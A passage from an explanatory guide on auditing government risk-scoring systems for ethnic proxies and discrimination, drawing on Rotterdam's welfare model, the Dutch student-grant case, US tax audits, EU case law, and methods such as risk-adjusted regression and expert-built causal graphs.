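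An input can also be a proxy under the statistical definition but not under the causal one. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a hiring program that rates the vocabulary in application letters. If education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less likely to be religious, the program will favour non-religious applicants, although religion has no effect on vocabulary.

The statistical definition is the safest for a first search because it leaves out the fewest inputs. The definition based on use is the most damning for an office, because an input that meets it has no other reason to be in the score. But real inputs are often mixed. Foreign income, for example, may both cause mistakes and attract extra checks, in which case only part of its predictive power comes from ethnicity.

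### The Rotterdam welfare-fraud model

The best-documented test for proxies in a working government score examined a model that Rotterdam used between 2017 and 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 or so with the highest scores. Some had to hand over bank statements, and others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

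In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how journalists examined the model. The journalists sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, Rotterdam disclosed the most. It released the source code, the list of variables, its own evaluations and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But the code of the file containing the charts included the real data, without names or postcodes. The city later confirmed that this was a mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data.

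The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about the recipient, with every new tree correcting the errors of those before it. The city had trained it on people it had already investigated. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. About 20 inputs concerned language, and the journalists considered these the model's strongest proxies for ethnicity. They covered which of 265 languages a person spoke, their skill in Dutch, and whether they had met the Dutch-language requirement for welfare recipients.

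Braun and colleagues tested the inputs in two ways, counting a person as flagged if their score would fall in the top tenth. The first test compared actual recipients with and without a given characteristic. For the second, they made two copies of the dataset, gave the characteristic to everyone in one copy and to nobody in the other, and scored both.

| Comparison | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
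| Language requirement not met, compared with met | Actual recipients | Almost 2 times as likely to be flagged |
| Language requirement not met, compared with met 720 days ago | Altered copies | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Poor Dutch on all the relevant inputs, compared with strong Dutch | Altered copies | About 2.2 times as likely |
| Migrant mother, compared with single Dutch man | Altered copies | More than 5 times as likely |

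The drop from almost 2 to about 1.5 suggests that some of the difference between actual recipients came from other characteristics shared by people who hadn't met the requirement. The last row changes many characteristics at once, including gender, parenthood and money problems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ethnicity. According to the city's own evaluation, age influenced scores more than language or any other characteristic, with young people scoring higher. However, the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880.

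These tests measure how much the score relies on its inputs. The journalists had no data on ethnicity, so they could not measure how well the language inputs predicted it in Rotterdam. They based their case that language is a proxy on the judgment of Dutch watchdogs and on national figures, which show that 51 per cent of people on municipal benefits had a non-Western migration background and 9 per cent a Western one. Rotterdam refused to provide its own figures. Not all minority languages raised the risk. Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were under-represented among the people flagged, while recipients with the code "0", which the city could not explain, were over-represented. Inputs like these can burden some minorities and spare others, and an average over everyone with a migration background would hide that.

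The journalists also did not have the labels, so they could not check whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often. The altered copies included some unlikely people, such as recipients over 60 with small children, even though Braun and colleagues had identified more than 130 dependencies between inputs and tried to respect them. They repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results.

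The model also did not perform very well. The city found it 50 per cent better than random selection. Random checks found violations in about 21 per cent of cases, so the model would find them in roughly 30 per cent. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after outside auditors had criticised it. The city said its own assessments had found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. It accepted the journalists' general findings and concluded that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migration background, though it noted that some people born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. The city's code had included a script to test whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or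 relationship status, but not by language. The city confirmed that it had never used the script.

### When the law treats a proxy as ethnicity

Under the EU's racial equality directive of 2000, an office can try to justify indirect discrimination but generally not direct discrimination, so it matters whether the law treats a proxy as ethnicity itself. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination on the ground of origin, so an office can try to justify it. If language counted as ethnicity, the office would have almost no room to do so.

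In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a practice that distinguished between districts and did not mention Roma. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. King and Oliveira (2016) summarise the judgment as holding that a practice is direct discrimination if ethnic origin determined the decision to impose the worse treatment. The reason for choosing a neutral-looking criterion therefore matters.

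The Court of Justice of the EU's *Jyske Finans* (2017) judgment made it harder to equate an input with ethnicity. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied for a car loan with his partner. The lender asked him for a passport or residence permit because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and its free-trade partners. It did not ask his partner, who was born in Denmark, for extra identification. The Court held that ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as language, religion and culture, and that country of birth alone is not enough to establish it. It also rejected the claim of *indirect* discrimination, because the rule applied to everyone born outside those countries and did not single out a particular ethnic group.

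Taken literally, that second part would protect almost any score that disadvantages foreigners in general. The Court was less restrictive in a December 2025 case about Danish public housing. Danish law required some estates to reduce their share of family housing if, among other things, more than half the residents were "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release on the judgment, country of birth and nationality are still not enough on their own to establish someone's ethnicity. But a criterion can be directly linked to ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic groups, and the documents that led to the law can help show that link. The Court added that indirect discrimination need not affect only one ethnic origin.

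Atrey (2026), in *Addressing Xenophobia in EU Law*, says the Court found the distinction between Westerners and non-Westerners discriminatory, but according to the press release that decision is left to the Danish court. Either way, a score that flags people with ties to countries outside Europe is now more exposed to a legal challenge than it was after *Jyske Finans*. The judgment also affects the old argument about the citizenship indicator in the Dutch childcare model. The data protection authority's caution about calling it racial discrimination still has some support, since nationality is not ethnicity by itself. Amnesty's view has gained support too, because a category as broad as "not Dutch" is no longer exempt merely because it contains many ethnic groups.

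Weerts and colleagues try to derive from such case law a test that a claimant or developer could apply. They say an input amounts to direct discrimination if it has an "inextricable link" with the protected characteristic and a significant influence on a worse outcome. They argue that courts expect more than a strong correlation to establish this link. The claimant must be able to say that they would not have met the criterion for worse treatment but for their characteristic. In a British case, a swimming pool was free for people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 62 paid only because he was a man. British judges accept such a link only if everyone the criterion disadvantages has the characteristic, whereas the EU court has sometimes been satisfied with less.

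The foreign-income flag would probably fail this test, although it raises the chance that someone belongs to the second group to 86 per cent. A thousand people in the first group also have the flag, and some recipients have foreign income for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. The office would then face a claim of indirect discrimination. Combining age with years on the register would reveal much more, but mainly about whether someone has lived abroad, which under *Jyske Finans* is not the same as ethnicity.

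Weerts and colleagues warn that a model that passes their test may still discriminate directly, because the case law is inconsistent and because direct discrimination can also lie in a decision-maker's reasons. They leave that second form aside because nobody has worked out how to apply it to a machine, but it can still apply to the people who build one. The Dutch tax authority used surnames ending in "-ic" and donations to a mosque as signs of possible income tax fraud, according to *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (2024), guidance from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission. It is hard to think of a reason to pick out a surname ending except what it suggests about a person's origin. An auditor who finds a suspicious input should therefore test the data and also look for emails and design notes that explain why the input is there.

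The British guidance counts nationality and citizenship as part of race, while the EU directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The guidance lists names, addresses, postcodes and facial images as proxy data for race, and warns that using such data to deduce ethnicity will usually bring the same data protection duties as using ethnicity itself. It repeats the data regulator's advice to run a "proxy analysis" of any model and then decide whether to remove or adjust the inputs the analysis identifies. Its example is a fraud score that rises with the days a person takes off work to care for someone, which would lead investigators disproportionately to women.

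The commission has since applied the same reasoning to job advertising. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, the notice for a 2026 talk by the commission's AI compliance lead, lists "current employer", "education" and "group membership" as seemingly neutral attributes that can act as hidden proxies when employers target job adverts on LinkedIn. The notice describes this as a risk of indirect discrimination. It also announces a new project on how government departments should weigh equality when they develop or buy AI.

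## Measuring the gap between ethnic groups

An agency cannot compare how its score treats ethnic groups unless it knows, at least roughly, who belongs to which group. The Dutch benefits department and the student finance agency DUO held no such data, and neither does the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An agency can ask people their ethnicity, look up countries of birth in a register, let a statistics office match the records and return totals, or estimate ethnicity from names and addresses. Every method misclassifies some people, which can shrink or inflate the measured gap.

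### Finding out who belongs to which group

Asking people their ethnicity shows how they see themselves. But people the agency has investigated have the most reason to refuse to answer, and if many do, the answers will understate the gap. People's answers can also differ from what a caseworker assumes from a surname, and staff who treat groups differently act on that assumption.

Register data are not affected by people refusing to answer, but they record birthplace, which is only a rough guide to ethnicity. The Dutch statistics office CBS assigns people born abroad to their own country of birth, and people born in the Netherlands to a parent's country of birth, using the mother's if both parents were born abroad. A child born in Jakarta to Dutch diplomats is therefore classed as having a non-European origin, while a student born in Rotterdam to a German mother and a Moroccan father is classed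 as having a European one. A student whose grandparents came from Suriname but whose parents were born in the Netherlands counts as Dutch, even though a caseworker or landlord might see them as Surinamese.

How an office groups these countries also affects the result. CBS used to divide people into "Western" and "non-Western". The non-Western category covered Turkey, Africa, Latin America and Asia, except for Indonesia and Japan, which CBS counted as Western because of their migrants' social and economic position. Critics objected that the division ranked people by how close they seemed to the Dutch, and in 2017 the government's scientific council advised dropping it. In 2022 CBS switched to a classification by continent that gives more weight to where people themselves were born. The new categories are more neutral but still coarse. "Outside Europe", for example, includes both American and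 Eritrean students, and if officials treat only the Eritreans with suspicion, the category's average will understate the effect on them.

DUO's data show that a broad category can hide large differences between the groups within it. Between 2012 and 2023 the agency used a simple score from 0 to 180 to look for students who wrongly received the higher grant for living away from home. The score gave more points to vocational students, younger students and students registered close to their parents' address. In 2014, 22 per cent of recipients had a non-European migration background, compared with 43.5 per cent of those in the highest risk category. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European migrants accounted for almost all of the difference, making up 12.5 per cent of recipients and 32.5 per cent of the highest category. Students born outside Europe made up 9.5 per cent of recipients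 and 11 per cent of the highest category.

These figures come from *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms. CBS supplied the origins of more than 300,000 students, but only as totals for 1,401 groups, such as vocational students of a certain age. It protected individuals by rounding the totals to tens and releasing nothing on groups of ten people or fewer. The totals cover every recipient on the chosen dates, so they have no sampling error. Rounding hardly matters for a group of thousands, but a reported 20 could be anything from 15 to 24. The auditors had to choose their groups in advance and could not follow individual students or adjust for other characteristics later.

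Before CBS supplied these totals, the evidence on DUO was much weaker. It rested on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). According to Algorithm Audit's first report on the case, lawyers had told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they were helping (97.6 per cent) had a migration background. This was a good reason to investigate, but it was a poor measure of the gap because students who find a lawyer are not typical of those DUO checked.

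### Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses

When no register records ethnicity, researchers can estimate it. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) does this for 148 million US tax returns. The method starts from the share of Black people in the population and updates it using the taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose the share is 12 per cent, or odds of 12 to 88. If the first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times as common, the odds increase by a factor of 24, which gives a 77 per cent probability that the taxpayer is Black.

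The multiplication assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race. They often are not, because relatives and people from similar backgrounds tend to live near each other, so the method counts the same evidence more than once. Elzayn and colleagues checked their estimates by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which voters state their own race. The estimated probabilities roughly agreed with the actual shares.

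A probability does not assign anyone to a group, so the researcher still has to use the probabilities to estimate each group's audit rate. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have an 80 per cent probability of being Black, based on their names and addresses, and another 1,000 each have a 20 per cent probability. The tax authority audits 18 people in the first set and 12 in the second. At least two situations could produce these numbers.

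| | Audits depend only on race | Audits depend only on neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, Black taxpayers | 2% | 1.68% |
| Audit rate, other taxpayers | 1% | 1.32% |
| True gap (percentage points) | 1 | 0.36 |

One way to estimate the gap is to count each taxpayer as partly Black and partly not, for instance 0.8 and 0.2. This gives a gap of 0.36 percentage points whether audits depend only on race or only on what names and addresses reveal, and it is correct in the second case. Another way is to draw a straight line through the audit rates. The rate rises from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent as the estimated probability that a taxpayer is Black rises from 20 to 80 per cent, so extending the line to 0 and 100 per cent gives a gap of 1 point. This is correct if audits depend only on race.

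Elzayn and colleagues proved that the true gap lies between the two estimates if both kinds of dependence have the same sign. This was the case in North Carolina, where Black taxpayers had a higher audit rate than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and within each race the audit rate rose with that probability. The researchers could therefore report a range without knowing anyone's race for certain, but outside the states with voter records that include race, they had to assume that the same pattern holds.

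### What data protection law allows

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from processing special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, so an agency that wants to record ethnicity needs an exception. The EU's AI Act created one in 2024. Its Article 10(5) let providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

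The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since replaced that exception by deleting Article 10(5) and adding Article 4a. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems, and systems that are not high-risk. A benefits agency that bought its score from a company can now rely on the exception itself. For these additional users and systems, the article creates no obligation to look for bias.

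The first condition is that the organisation cannot detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also pseudonymise the data, restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. If group totals from a statistics office are enough to measure the gap, the first condition probably rules out collecting each person's ethnicity. The ban on access by other parties may also prevent an agency from giving the data to an outside auditor. Both conditions favour an arrangement like DUO's, in which the auditor receives only totals.

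In a joint opinion of January 2026, European data protection authorities recommended allowing such processing only where the risk of harm from bias was sufficiently serious, according to Mondaq. The duties for many high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A second Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

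The exception may also not cover the simplest scores. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, a 2024 report on DUO, notes that a formula like DUO's may not count as an AI system under the Act. An agency that writes its own scorecard might therefore need another legal ground in the GDPR. One chapter of *Samen voor gelijkheid* (2025), a collection of essays on the future of Dutch equality law from the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, proposes starting points for rules on "equality data".

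An agency with no ethnicity data can still look for groups with unusual scores. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried this on DUO's score. Their program starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which high-risk labels vary most. It then tests, on students it had set aside, whether the cluster with the most high-risk labels differs from the rest. That cluster contained more vocational students, more who lived near their parents and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. This matched the CBS figures on students with a non-European background.

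The program largely reproduced DUO's scoring rule because it grouped students by the same three characteristics that DUO used to score them. Linking the cluster to ethnicity still requires someone who knows which ethnic groups more often study at vocational schools and live near their parents. Holstege and colleagues therefore describe the tool as a starting point for human experts.

### Selection rates, hit rates and error rates

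Once the groups are known, an auditor can compare them in several ways. In the earlier welfare office example, the files flag foreign income for 1,000 of the 10,000 recipients in the first ethnic group and 6,000 of the 10,000 in the second. Suppose the office checks 20 per cent of flagged recipients and 4 per cent of the rest.

The selection rate is the share of a group that the office chooses for checks. It is 5.6 per cent in the first group (200 + 360 people out of 10,000) and 13.6 per cent in the second (1,200 + 160). Equal selection rates are called statistical parity. An auditor should report both the difference (8 percentage points) and the ratio (2.4), because when checks are rare the difference can look negligible even though the ratio is large.

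Selection rates are a natural first measure of indirect discrimination because they show whether a rule disadvantages one group, which is why Holstege and colleagues chose them. They cite a case in which the EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination in pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers, because more than 80 per cent of part-time workers in Spain were women. A gap in selection rates does not show whether the agency has a sufficient justification.

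The hit rate, the share of checks that find a violation, can differ between ethnic groups even if everyone faces the same rule. People often use it as a test for prejudice, reasoning that if officials need less evidence to check members of one group, those checks should find violations less often. But suppose an office checks everyone whose risk is above 10 per cent, and each of two groups has 1,000 such people. If they all have a 60 per cent risk in the first group and a 20 per cent risk in the second, the office will find about 600 violations in the first and 200 in the second. Someone who saw only the hit rates would conclude that officials need less evidence to check the second group, although the threshold was the same.

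The hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Comparing borderline cases is a better test of whether one group faces a lower threshold, because the difference would show up among people just above it. For this test, the office needs enough borderline cases and accurate risk estimates.

Error rates measure how often a score is wrong, separately for people who followed the rule and people who broke it. The false positive rate is the share of rule-followers whom the score selects, and the false negative rate is the share of rule-breakers whom it misses. Equal error rates across groups may conflict with equal hit rates. A dispute about the American score COMPAS made this conflict widely known.

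US courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica studied more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no recorded new offence within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black people and about 23 per cent of white people as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made the score, replied that the rating meant nearly the same for both groups. Of those rated higher risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants had reoffended.

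Both sets of figures were right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why with an equation that holds for any score:

```
false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − h)/h × (1 − m)
```

In Broward County, about 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. A score's hit rate is the share of people it flags as high risk who go on to reoffend. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a score with the same hit rate for both cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both, unless it makes no mistakes. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

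Because p counts only recorded offences, heavier policing of one group can raise that group's p and create part of the conflict. A welfare office has the further problem that it cannot calculate error rates from its ordinary checks, because nobody knows how many of the people it did not check had broken the rules.

### When adjustment hides a gap

An official faced with selection rates of 5.6 and 13.6 per cent could correctly answer that the office treats people with the same file alike. In both groups, it checks 20 per cent of people with the flag and 4 per cent of people without it. An analyst who adjusts for the flag by comparing only people with the same value will therefore find no gap.

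Whether this adjustment is reasonable depends on whether people with the flag really break the rule more often. Suppose the office checks a random sample. It might find that 5 per cent of people both with and without the flag are receiving a benefit unlawfully, or it might find that 10 per cent of people with the flag are, compared with 2 per cent of people without it.

| | First group, flag irrelevant | Second group, flag irrelevant | First group, flag predictive | Second group, flag predictive |
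|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 5.6% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| Unlawful receipt in the group | 5% | 5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Hit rate | 5% | 5% | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Share of rule-followers checked | 5.6% | 13.6% | 5.5% | 13.3% |

If the flag is irrelevant to risk, the office checks the second group 2.4 times as often for no benefit. A comparison of hit rates would still suggest no bias, because the rates are equal. If the flag is predictive, people with the flag are five times as likely to break the rule and five times as likely to face a check, so selection follows risk. The hit rates then differ, and a naive reading would suggest bias against the first group. Even in this case, people in the second group who follow the rules are 2.4 times as likely to face a check as their counterparts in the first. These calculations cannot determine whether that burden is acceptable.

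*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two mistakes in choosing which variables to adjust for. Omitted-variable bias arises when the analyst leaves out something that affects risk. If the flag is predictive and the analyst ignores it, the office appears to check the second group more for no reason. Included-variable bias arises when the analyst adjusts for something unrelated to risk, or gives a variable more weight than its relation to risk justifies. If the flag is irrelevant and the analyst adjusts for it, the adjustment hides an unjustified gap. Adjusting for every available variable protects against the first mistake but makes the second more likely.

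Their solution, risk-adjusted regression, uses all the variables to estimate risk and then adjusts only for that estimate. The analyst first estimates each person's risk r(x) from everything in the file, x. The second step is a regression such as

```
selected = a + b × group + c × r(x)
```

where b measures the gap between people with the same risk. If the flag is irrelevant, everyone in the example has a risk of 5 per cent, so the regression compares the whole groups and b is the full 8 points. If the flag is predictive, the regression compares people at 10 per cent risk with each other and people at 2 per cent with each other, and b is zero. Finally, the analyst tests how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the answer. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York, where it suits the decision to frisk someone, because the purpose of a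 frisk is to find weapons.

The method depends on an accurate risk estimate. If selective checking has distorted the records behind that estimate, adjusting for it makes part of the gap that the checking created look justified. The method also needs a clear purpose, because an agency that wants to recover money will estimate a different risk from one that wants to catch deliberate fraud.

### Random checks as a yardstick

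Random checks give a better estimate of risk because a person's chance of being checked does not depend on anything in their file. They also let an office estimate error rates, since they include people the score would not have selected. In the example, an office could distinguish the two cases by randomly checking 300 people with the flag and 300 without it. If the flag is irrelevant, the office should find about 15 violations in each sample. If it is predictive, the office should find about 30 among people with the flag and 6 among those without it.

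Smaller differences take far more checks to detect. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 3 and 4 per cent requires roughly 5,300 random checks per group. DUO selected only 2,810 students for checks from its entire 2014 population. It drew random samples in 2014 and 2017, but they were too small for Algorithm Audit to compare students of different origins.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls it a mistake to build risk profiles using random samples as "ground truth", meaning a benchmark accepted as fact. It also argues that nobody can reliably measure a person's risk of committing fraud, that agencies use inaccurate substitutes, such as new arrests in place of new offences, and that data about people always reflect the institutions that collect them.

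This objection is strong where a violation is partly a matter of judgment. An investigator who visits a student's address must decide whether the student really lives there. A student who sleeps on a sofa bed in an uncle's flat has less evidence to show than one with a private room, and may face a more sceptical investigator. Random selection gives both students the same chance of a visit, but it cannot make investigators treat the evidence equally or correct a legal definition that counts honest mistakes as fraud. The objection is weaker when a check only compares two figures, such as the wages a recipient declared and those the employer reported.

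Agencies can test for unequal judgment by asking a second official to assess the same evidence without names or origins. And random checks are still a better yardstick than ordinary records, which contain the same judgments and selective checking besides. Using them to measure a score is also different from using them to build one, which is what Amnesty criticises most directly. (The Staatscommissie would have agencies use random checks *instead* of profiling, an option that belongs with the choice of remedy.)

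### The Dutch student grant

Algorithm Audit measured selection at each step of DUO's process, so its figures show where the gap arose. The score sorted students into risk categories from very high to very low, plus one for unknown risk. An employee then went down the list and manually chose students to check, following work instructions. In 2014, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be in one of the two highest categories, and 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a check.

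| Share with a non-European background | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 22.0% | about 39% |
| After the risk score | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Chosen by hand for a check | 63.2% | 69.1% |

The score contributed to the gap mainly through education and distance from parents. In 2014, 63.3 per cent of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13.2 per cent at universities. Students with that background also lived closer to their parents. Age narrowed the gap, because these students were older on average and the score gave more points to younger students, but not by enough to cancel the other two effects.

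Manual selection added even more to the gap. Among students with the same high-risk label, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen for a check as those of Dutch origin. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this. The instructions excluded student residences from home visits and told staff to consider whether the student lived with relatives and how many people shared the floor space. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but did not investigate what caused the gap at this step.

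A single comparison between ethnic groups can mislead. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a high-risk label, so the score appears not to disadvantage them. But DUO put students in the unknown category if it had no address for either parent, which was often the case for refugees and other migrants. Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still over-represented at the top of the risk scale, much as in 2014. Students in the unknown category were also checked, and in 2014 those with a non-European background were 2.3 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin.

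Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong. Because their chance of selection was 6.2 times higher, a smaller share of their checks ended in such a visit. Their hit rate was therefore probably higher, although some visits never took place. Defenders of DUO could cite this to justify the selection, but it could also mean that the instructions picked out students whose housing was hard to explain, or that investigators were quicker to find a violation at some addresses. Algorithm Audit could not examine bias in the visits, and it concluded that the data could not show whether students with a migration background broke the rules more often.

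Objections to DUO's decisions succeeded equally often in all groups. This is reassuring about the objection procedure but is weak evidence about the visits, because the people who object are a selected group and an official reviews the same evidence. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024 and later announced that it would reverse every decision based on the system.

### US tax audits

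Elzayn and colleagues had a large set of random checks, which the Dutch auditors lacked. The IRS carried out 780,000 ordinary audits of returns for 2014. Between 2010 and 2014 it also audited nearly 72,000 randomly selected returns almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues used the ordinary audits to measure the gap and the random ones to look for its causes.

The IRS audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others by the weighted estimate, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. These estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although race was not an input. The results were similar for other years and other ways of estimating race.

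The Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to people with low or middling earnings from work, may explain part of the gap in audit rates. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. But Black claimants were also between 2.9 and 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants, so the difference in claim rates cannot explain the whole gap. Among people who did not claim, the gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points. Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70 to 73 per cent of the overall gap to differences between Black and non-Black claimants, but other ways of dividing it up give anything from 32 to 83 per cent, so the exact share is uncertain.

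Random audits suggest that Black claimants underreport more tax on average. But when Elzayn and colleagues compared people who had underreported similar amounts, which is close to a risk adjustment, they found that the IRS still audited Black claimants more often at every level of underreporting.

They then trained their own selection models on the random audits, using different prediction targets. Models trained to predict overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others. Models trained to predict total underreported tax selected them less often, because the claimants who underreport the most tend to hide business income and are disproportionately non-Black. Returns from Black claimants more often break the rules on which children count towards the credit. The IRS says publicly that its main programme for auditing claimants looks for overclaimed credits, so its choice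 of target accounts for much of the gap.

Even against that target, the gap was larger than the differences in overclaiming would justify. Elzayn and colleagues found some evidence that the inputs, such as indicators of child custody, do not predict equally well for Black and non-Black claimants. They could not publish a test of the real model because the IRS keeps its details confidential to stop taxpayers from gaming the selection.

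## Drawing a causal graph with experts

Selection rates show that the welfare office in the running example checks the second ethnic group more often than the first, but not why. A causal graph lists the pathways that could cause this difference, so that people can dispute them one by one.

*The role of causal modelling in official statistics* (Pijpers and Boeters, 2023), a CBS discussion paper, illustrates the difference between direct and indirect effects with a well-known study of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a significantly larger share of men than of women. Of its 85 departments, six were biased against men, four against women, and the rest showed no bias. The causal graph has a direct arrow from gender to admission and an indirect path through the choice of department. Most of the gap came from the choice of department. The gap could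 still be harmful, because engineering departments may have aimed their advertising at men, and women may have applied elsewhere for fear of rejection. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) recommends causal models partly because they make the assumptions behind such judgments explicit.

### Choosing the variables and the people to ask

An assessor can start from the score's inputs and ask experts what determines each one, including things that no agency records, such as an official's suspicion. There are soon too many possible arrows to ask about, since Rotterdam's 315 inputs alone form 49,455 pairs and any pair could have an arrow. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) considers asking about every arrow infeasible even for graphs of moderate size, so it selects the most informative questions. Assessors can also group related inputs, such as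 Rotterdam's 20 or so language inputs, into one variable, although this hides differences between individual languages.

Next, the assessor puts the variables in chronological order, because a later event cannot cause an earlier one. In the welfare office, ethnicity comes first, followed by foreign income and household type, then any earlier check and the violation it found, and finally the score. The order depends on when somebody recorded each value. If an investigator changed the household type after a home visit, the recorded value is a result of the check and cannot explain it. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (Helwegen, Louizos and Forré, 2020), a study of Dutch welfare data, therefore used background data from before January 2015 and counted only violations that authorities established after that date.

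No single profession knows the whole process, so the assessor needs people with different kinds of knowledge.

| Person | A useful question |
|---|---|
| Caseworker | What makes you look at a file when the score gives you no reason to? |
| Data steward | When does this field get its value, and who can change it? |
| Investigator or police officer | Who decides where you go, and what do they base it on? |
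| Social scientist | Which circumstances differ between the groups, and what is the evidence? |
| Recipient or resident | What did officials ask you that they didn't ask your neighbours? |

Helwegen and colleagues consulted social researchers, data specialists and law enforcers for their graph, but their paper does not list any recipients among those consulted. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Humility* that affected communities may know about informal practices and discrimination that administrative data represent poorly.

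### Asking about arrows

Experts should answer separately before they meet, because their views can differ a great deal. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, asked 20 people to judge pairs of variables from a textbook graph about lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. Some participants were confident about nearly every pair, while others were confident about only a few. The group broadly agreed on some pairs, but answers were widely spread on others. An agency that asks only one expert may therefore get a very different graph depending on whom it asks.

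Agreement can be much higher on a narrow question. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) asked two experts to name the direct causes of a credit decision and to label each arrow as acceptable or not. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the experts scored 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are acceptable. But two caseworkers who follow the same work instructions may agree perfectly and both be wrong. Lin and colleagues expect individual errors to partly cancel out in a large group, but a misconception that everyone shares will remain. They suggest repeating questions in different forms to catch inconsistent answers.

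The wording of the questions matters because people easily confuse a direct effect with one that runs through another variable. An expert who knows that people with foreign income face more checks is likely to say yes to "Does ethnicity affect checks?" A better question is whether two recipients with the same foreign income, but from different ethnic groups, would face the same chance of a check. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) simulated an expert who could not tell a direct arrow from a chain, and found that this expert's answers let wrong arrows into the graph but did not keep true ones out. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) models an expert's judgment that an arrow exists separately from their judgment about its direction, and an interviewer can also ask about the two separately. Experts who are unsure about arrows may still be able to say which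 variable comes earlier in the causal order. Lin and colleagues consider such answers more robust to expert error, but less specific.

The experts can then compare their answers, for example with the Delphi method, in which people answer alone, see the others' answers and reasons, and revise their own. BARD, a project funded by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, applies this method to causal graphs. The assessor should write down the reason for each arrow and the name of anyone who still disagrees. Pijpers and Boeters similarly marked the arrows in a graph of Dutch school selection with the studies that supported them, from a set of 18.

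### A draft for the welfare office

Suppose the office's score uses foreign income and past violations, and the first meeting produces this draft:

```
ethnicity      → foreign income
foreign income → earlier check
foreign income → past violation
earlier check  → past violation
foreign income → score
past violation → score
```

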